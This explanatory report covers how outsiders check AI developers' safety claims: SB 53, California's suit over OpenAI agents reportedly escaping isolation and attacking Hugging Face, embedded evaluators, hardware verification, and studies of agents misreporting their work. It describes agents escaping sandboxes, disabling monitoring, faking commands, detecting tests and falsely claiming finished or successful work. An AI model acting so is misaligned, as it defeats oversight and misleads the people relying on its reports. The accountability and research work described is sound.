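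Before 2026, a company that had skipped a test could say "we followed our framework" and risk only embarrassment. It now risks a fine and a lawsuit in which it may have to hand over internal documents. The fine, at most $1 million, is small for companies of this size. If delaying a release by a month would cost a company $10 million, it would gain by lying even if it were certain to pay the full fine. Companies probably have more to fear from the publicity and from handing over documents.

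SB 53 also gives developers a reason to delete promises they might not keep, since promising less reduces their legal risk. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see that a promise is gone, but the law doesn't prevent its removal. Anthropic's revision came less than two months after the law took effect, though the company gave competition as its reason.

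The first public dispute under SB 53 was about the meaning of OpenAI's framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and as a precaution treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to launch at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

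OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

The two sides would have to agree on what the framework required before more testing of the model could settle this dispute. OpenAI may have intended the narrower reading all along, since drafters often fail to foresee how a sentence will apply. But it wrote the sentence, and it offered that reading when the broader one would have delayed a product. Earlier drafts or internal instructions could show which reading its staff had been using before February. An observer without access to these should treat the case as unresolved and give less weight to the framework's other ambiguous promises.

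### Who discovered the attack on Hugging Face

Dates are a useful test of how open a company is, because other people often have their own record of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and the main dates are these:

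- 11 to 13 July: the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced the incident.

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out what had happened, and by then the victim had already gone public. OpenAI then told the public quickly, within about a day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

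The one-day delay is fairly weak evidence of OpenAI's candour. Once Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and investigators were looking for the source, even a secretive company would have had good reason to come forward before somebody named it. The week before the delay is stronger evidence that OpenAI's monitoring failed, because a company whose monitoring worked should have noticed hundreds of its agents attacking another company for two and a half days.

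California disputes when OpenAI could have known. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI discovered the problem late but disclosed it quickly, whereas if they ignored them, the company had known something important for weeks when it made its announcement. Internal messages and alert logs could show whether staff saw the signs.

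IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint says that OpenAI and third parties identified several similar incidents only after that attack, including intrusions into foreign government databases of sensitive health information. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations. To judge how promptly it notified them, an observer would need to know when OpenAI first had evidence of each intrusion and when each organisation heard about it. The organisations could confirm the second date without relying on OpenAI.

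An incident that outsiders have not noticed is a better test of candour. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, so reporting it counts in OpenAI's favour. But the company was already under investigation and may have expected the state to find out.

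SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the 15 days begin at discovery, a company with poor monitoring can go months without having to report an incident. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a break-in that physically harms nobody unless it meets another part of the definition.

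### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. At the end of September, his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for information. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The suit relies on two older laws that were not written for AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The first page of the complaint cites both laws but not SB 53.

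According to IBTimes UK, the first count alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The state could win on this count because of the unauthorised access alone, without the court deciding whether OpenAI's statements were misleading. Anyone who wants to know whether the company deceived the public will therefore have to read the judgment, not just the result.

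The statements at issue are mostly reports about the present, not promises, so they were true or false when OpenAI made them. According to California, OpenAI assured the public that it closely monitored its models and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent escape. An escape is good evidence that the claim about secure environments was false.

California's courts have long treated a business practice as "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company intended it to. A judgment for the state would therefore not establish that OpenAI's managers knew their assurances were wrong.

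OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had made a transparent effort to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. Similar escapes at other developers would make it more plausible that OpenAI was careful and unlucky. They wouldn't resolve the claim about misleading statements, which depends on whether OpenAI described its own controls accurately.

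The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been since July. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The admission is strong evidence that there were at least that many incidents, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate. It isn't evidence of 80 cyberattacks, because an agent can escape human control without attacking anyone.

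Bonta also has reason to present the case strongly, since he is an elected official and lawyers write complaints to win. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. But unlike public argument, the suit may give the state access to documents that OpenAI did not select, and it allows a judge to decide whether the redactions were justified.

The civil penalties alone are unlikely to matter much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, though it could count in other ways. The state is also asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

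The suit could also lead other developers to investigate less or publish less, because California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its case, including the count of more than 80 incidents and the October report on disabled monitoring. California could reduce this risk as EPA does, by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that a developer reports before anyone else finds them. This would work only if developers think the state has a fair chance of discovering the incidents they don't report.

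## Outside evaluators and other checks on AI developers

Until recently, outsiders who tested an AI model for dangerous behaviour usually received only the finished version, shortly before its release. This let them measure what the model could do, but many of a developer's assurances are about how it trains, guards and uses models inside the company.

### What tests of a finished model miss

If a developer says its monitoring covered every AI agent its staff used last spring, testing the finished model can provide no evidence for or against the claim, because the model would be the same either way.

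Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for outside evaluators to start earlier and examine more than the finished model. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

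OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of how much a test can depend on the evaluator's access. Apollo tested whether the model GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead the company to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read records of the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the result.

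An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to some or all of what its staff can see. They can check the claim about monitoring against the alert logs, the training records and what employees remember. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic likens the role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas AI developers invite their evaluators and negotiate the terms.

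### What the companies promised and what they agreed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving this access. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

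| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | OpenAI-approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and intermediate models relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
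| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

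The arrangements differ most in the contact evaluators have with staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk only to employees whom the company has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Evaluators who can interview only people the company has approved are less likely to hear about problems that its managers don't know about or would rather hide.

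METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gives other evaluators much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing, but the partnership is at an early stage.

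If SecureBio writes honestly, a favourable review that it publishes is as informative as it would have been without Anthropic's veto. But when no review appears, Anthropic may have blocked an unfavourable one, so readers need to know which reviews a company has commissioned as well as which it has allowed to be published. A veto can also tempt an evaluator to soften its findings to avoid being blocked.

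METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but work done mainly for the company gives outsiders less to judge OpenAI by.

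METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* rules out payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Forgoing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest found among Gujarat's auditors, because the developers still choose their evaluators. An unpaid evaluator that depends on a company for access also has a reason not to upset it.

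The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the terms of its pilot. SecureBio's arrangement is the weakest on independence because SecureBio can't publish without permission. METR has much better access at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI, where Transluce has to ask for anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce's arrangement is strong on transparency because Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

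Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks OpenAI is plausibly meeting its weaker commitment under the White House Accord. He also welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

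### How Apollo tests a claim

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. At OpenAI it will assess these four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
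3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For each claim, the evaluator works out what evidence would count against it, then looks for that evidence. To test the claim about internal use, for example, Apollo would look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's records. It will then publish its methods and conclusions, along with any questions it could not assess.

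That last part matters because, as with factory inspections, a clean result is weaker evidence if the evaluator could not look everywhere. Suppose a reader is 60% confident in the claim about internal use, and a search of all the records would have an 80% chance of finding an attempt at subversion if there was one. A clean result would then raise the reader's confidence to 88%. If Apollo could search only a random half of the records, a clean result would raise it to 71%.

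A developer's claims also need to be specific enough to test. In 2025 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex a task had to be, and suggested stating the claim in terms of how long a task takes. Without such a threshold, a developer could dismiss any counterexample by saying the task was too simple.

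A developer can also leave out the claims it is least sure of. If Apollo confirmed all four claims at OpenAI, it still would not have shown whether thieves could steal the company's model weights. The evaluator can reduce this problem by proposing claims of its own and publishing any that the developer declines to make.

### When OpenAI must attest to what employees say

An embedded evaluator will hear things from employees that aren't written down anywhere. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that a particular fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

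The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Attestation also means the company can later be held responsible for a statement that nobody would otherwise have to answer for. But the rule gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may contradict it. Apollo can still use an employee's remark to decide where to look, if the relevant logs are within its agreed access.

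How much a refusal to sign a statement should lower a reader's confidence in it depends on what Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm. Suppose an employee says that a monitor ran throughout a training run, and a reader is 60% confident that it did. OpenAI's lawyers sometimes object to signing anything, so suppose it would sign the statement 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A signature would then raise the reader's confidence to 96%, and a refusal would lower it to 24%. If the lawyers instead blocked half of all true statements, a refusal would lower it only to 44%.

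Now suppose the employee says that the monitor was off for a week. OpenAI would refuse to attest to this if the employee was wrong, and might well refuse if he was right, so its refusal is weak evidence either way. A reader who learns only that OpenAI "declined an attestation" can't tell these cases apart. So Apollo's explanation must make clear which conclusion the missing attestation would have supported or weakened.

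### What outside reviews have found

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its own report, an internal critique and written answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether any staff had blown the whistle about the report. METR had to trust many of the answers, so its review would have been much weaker against a company determined to deceive it.

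METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It agreed that the risk was low but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had addressed many of the objections in the meantime, so the review also improved the report.

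METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have left the project beforehand without METR telling anyone. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These pressures all favour the companies, so an unfavourable conclusion in the report is stronger evidence than the absence of one.

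METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing a finished model or by reading only Hugging Face's account of the break-in.

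Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

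METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differ greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning but not check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

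For the section on AI that speeds up AI research, METR had much more access, including data collected over about 11 weeks and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A friendly evaluator would have had little reason to publish that disagreement, so it is good evidence of METR's independence.

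METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This estimate is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like fast progress. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment instead of checking the evidence themselves.

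### The critics of OpenAI's programme

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. Only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, she says, and none can read Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry may never raise it.

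The lack of staff Slack messages is a serious gap, because they could help settle disputes such as the one between California and OpenAI over what the company knew about escaping agents and when it knew it.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can use a set process to get company statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards is a real difficulty, but Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier despite it. Assessors who ask to speak to someone also reveal to OpenAI whom they want to question, which could put off a nervous employee.

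OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they worried the company was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted "to quietly walk back."

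The dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators. To show that, an observer would need to know the company's reasons, when it made the decisions and how it treated other staff who had done similar things. Former employees may also resent the company, but readers can test Korbak's main point without trusting him by comparing Altman's words with the terms that the assessors have published. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, some of the remaining staff may now hesitate to speak frankly to outsiders.

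### Whistleblowers

A developer's employees can still report what they know after an outside evaluator's visit has ended. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The more people who know about a violation, the harder it is to hide. If ten employees know and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If each has only a 2% chance, perhaps because they fear losing their jobs or own shares in the company, the chance that at least one reports it falls to 18%. Both figures may be too high, because employees influence one another and a single dismissal can silence a whole team.

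An insider's report may be wrong, or the insider may have a grudge. Such a report is often most useful for identifying which document a regulator or evaluator should ask for. The absence of reports is reassuring only if many employees would have known about a violation and could have reported it safely.

### Measuring computing hardware

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a computer file. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the largest model it could have trained.

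Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of a million billion operations a second, and in practice gets 40% of that speed. In 90 days, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the company would need more than nine months to train one. With 100,000 chips, it would need about a month.

This calculation gives only an upper limit, just as counting shell casings shows only how many shells a state could have filled. The company might have used the same chips to answer customers' questions. Counting chips also can't show whether a company ran its safety tests or whether its monitors worked.

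Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model. Inspectors could then check whether the declared training would have produced those weights. They would also track the supply of chips, so that a developer could not train a model on chips it had never declared.

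In the 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. The researchers warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

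It is more important for these approaches to be independent than for any one of them to be perfect. If each of the six had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a violator would have about a 5% chance of evading them all. If any trick that defeated one of the three technical approaches also defeated the other two, those three would count as one check, and the violator's chance would rise to about 13%.

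In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude that many ideal verification methods are not yet technically feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. States could already send inspectors to count chips, compare the count with sales records and question staff. Chips that securely report how they are being used, without exposing a developer's secrets, would need more development. For now the choice is partly political, because inspections that reveal more of a state's AI work to its rivals are easier to design but harder for that state to accept.

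### National intelligence

Governments can look for undeclared data centres without permission. A site with 10,000 advanced chips uses roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, and it needs cooling equipment and a power supply that may be visible in satellite images. Suppliers' records can show who bought the chips. A smaller site, or one inside an ordinary commercial data centre, is much harder to identify.

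Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. An intelligence agency would need intercepted messages or an informant to find out whether a developer skipped a test or ignored an alarm, and those kinds of sources misled American analysts about Iraq. A government that wants its own companies to win also has a motive to believe the worst about a foreign competitor. Several of the leading developers are American companies, and the law limits how American agencies can spy on them.

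Intelligence could be more useful for deciding where to inspect, as satellite images were in North Korea. But the IAEA could ask to visit the suspected waste sites because North Korea had accepted its inspections under a treaty. No treaty gives inspectors a similar right to enter AI data centres, so a state that turned them away would not break any agreement.

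## What AI agents say they did, compared with the record

A programmer can check an AI agent's report without a treaty or an inspector, because the software that runs the agent usually logs the commands it gives, the files it opens or changes, and the test results it gets back. If the agent reports that it ran the tests, the programmer can look for the run in the log. Factories and armed groups keep no comparable record of their own conduct.

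The log is independent evidence only if the agent can't alter it, which is usually but not always the case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear evidence of faked commands.

### What counts as an overclaim

An overclaim is an AI agent's report that it did or achieved something the record of its actions does not support. Smyth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the claim to contradict evidence the agent itself has received. Neither definition depends on the agent's intent.

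Suppose an agent has to run ten tests and report the results. If all ten pass and it reports this, but the code has a bug that the tests don't cover, the report is true even though the work is wrong. If one test fails, but the agent's software cuts that line from the output before the agent receives it, a report that all ten passed is an honest mistake. That report is an overclaim when compared with the full log, but not under the stricter definition. If the agent receives the failure, judges that the test failed and reports a pass anyway, the report is a deliberate falsehood.

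An agent can also mislead with a true statement, for example by running only six of the tests and reporting that it found no failures.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth and colleagues gave agents ordinary work and put them under no pressure to lie. In each of five tasks, the agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and explain what its review had covered. The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their developers' own software and four open-weight models in Claude Code, running each task 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

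In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Another AI model compared the reports from these runs with the list of unread files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the reports, didn't mention the unread files in 27.5%, and admitted leaving files unread in 19.6%.

Counting only explicit overclaims can make a model look more honest than it is. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 59% of its incomplete runs but admitted the gap in the other 41%, so it was more likely than Grok-4.6 to tell the user that the review was incomplete.

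An agent's claim to have read everything was weak evidence that it had, because 52.8% of the agents that didn't finish their reviews also made the claim. Even if every agent that finished made it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.9 (100% divided by 52.8%). Since 32% of the reviews were complete, the claim should raise an observer's confidence that a review was complete from 32% to at most 47%.

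The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in everyday work. The researchers used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

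### False reports of success in customer service

The share of failures that agents report as successes matters more when agents fail often. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations about flights, shop orders and phone problems. A database showed whether the agent had made the change the customer wanted. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of these, or 36%. But they succeeded in the other 8,146, so if they reported all those successes, about 93% of their claims of success were true.

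Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures on the airline and shop tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on the phone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may have discouraged false claims, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests before concluding that it did.

In a second set of tests, involving personal apps, two kinds of agent software marked every task they finished as a success, whether or not it had succeeded, so users could learn nothing from the mark. Advani excluded these two and found that the remaining agents, which ran on older models such as GPT-4o, claimed success in 75.8% of the failures where they gave a status.

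Companies often use another AI model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. None of the judges that Advani tested on the customer-service conversations scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to rate an agent as successful when its closing message was confident, even if it had failed.

### What programmers notice

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Inaccurate self-reports appeared in 22.58% of these episodes. This percentage doesn't measure how common such reports are across all sessions, because a session without complaints may contain an inaccurate report that the programmer didn't notice.

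The worst false reports may be among those that programmers miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail, including misrepresenting their actions. Users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. But the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more common. The rise in their share was also not statistically significant for either code-editor agents or command-line agents alone. Part of the rise may have come from programmers switching to command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of complaints.

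Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied cases from this collection in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success, for example by calling unfinished work done. Fewer misdescribed a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unfounded technical explanation. Users can easily notice that a feature doesn't work but may never question a false explanation, so overstated successes are probably overrepresented in the sample.

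Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The share of individual claims that were false must be lower, since the reports contained about six checkable claims on average. All the sessions came from programmers who had agreed to make their logs public, so private companies' results may differ.

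### Checking a report against the log

The hypothetical report below contains the kinds of error that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions. A programmer has asked an agent to raise a website's limit on password length, test the change and put it online.

| The agent's claim | What the log shows | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "All 120 tests pass" | All 120 passed after the last edit | Supported |
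| "I updated every password form" | The agent edited two forms and never opened the third | Overclaim |
| "The new version is live and healthy" | A health check passed, but it names the previous version | Overclaim |
| "The old limit came from a database setting" | The agent changed the setting and the forms together | Not settled |

The health check is the easiest of these for a programmer to misjudge, because searching the log will turn up a real check that passed. In one of the real sessions, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a check of an older version.

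*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that looked only for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers. A useful check has to establish which run or version produced the result.

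The log can't show whether the last claim in the table is true, because the agent never tested the two changes separately. It also can't show whether the 120 tests cover everything that matters, or whether an agent that opened a file considered its contents. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

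Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an AI model to compare each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. When simply asked to find such claims, the same model caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4%. A claim that a checker fails to confirm is not necessarily false. Human reviewers could trace most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' more cautious checker could not verify.

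### Whether the agent knew

Whether an agent's false report was deliberate depends on what the agent judged to be true at the time. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that all tests passed when the log records a failure. If the agent wrote in its reasoning just before the report that one test had failed, this is evidence of dishonesty, provided the reasoning reflects its actual judgment. Without the reasoning, an observer knows only that the report is false.

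Most of the studies show only that agents' reports were inaccurate. Smyth and colleagues, Advani, and Yang and colleagues compared reports with records, and Tang and colleagues relied on programmers' objections. Neither method tests whether the agent knew its report was false. An agent that admits an error after a user challenges it may have discovered the error only then. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *MCAIR* that a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions is not evidence of intentional deception.

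In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) come closer to showing that agents misreport knowingly. They gave four open-weight models simulated tasks in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, made an action unauthorised. When an agent had received that fact, acted anyway and reported on its work, the report was false in 5% of cases for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse Glimmer. Some agents took the action, asked for permission afterwards, and then reported that they couldn't complete the task because permission had been denied.

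Fayyazi and colleagues say the agent knew these reports were false, because it had all the relevant facts. When the agent had asked for permission only after acting, they also tried giving it a true log of its actions just before it reported. False reports fell only from 80% to 71%, so forgetting is unlikely to explain most of them. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that agents knowingly make false reports, though a model can receive a fact without taking it into account.

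### Asking for evidence

The way a user asks for a report can greatly reduce false claims of success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) collected 3,600 responses from six models on tasks where one of the agent's tools had failed. Without special instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. A general instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%. When the agent had to report its status, evidence, limitations and next action separately, the rate was 0.8%. The experiment doesn't show which part of this format made the difference.

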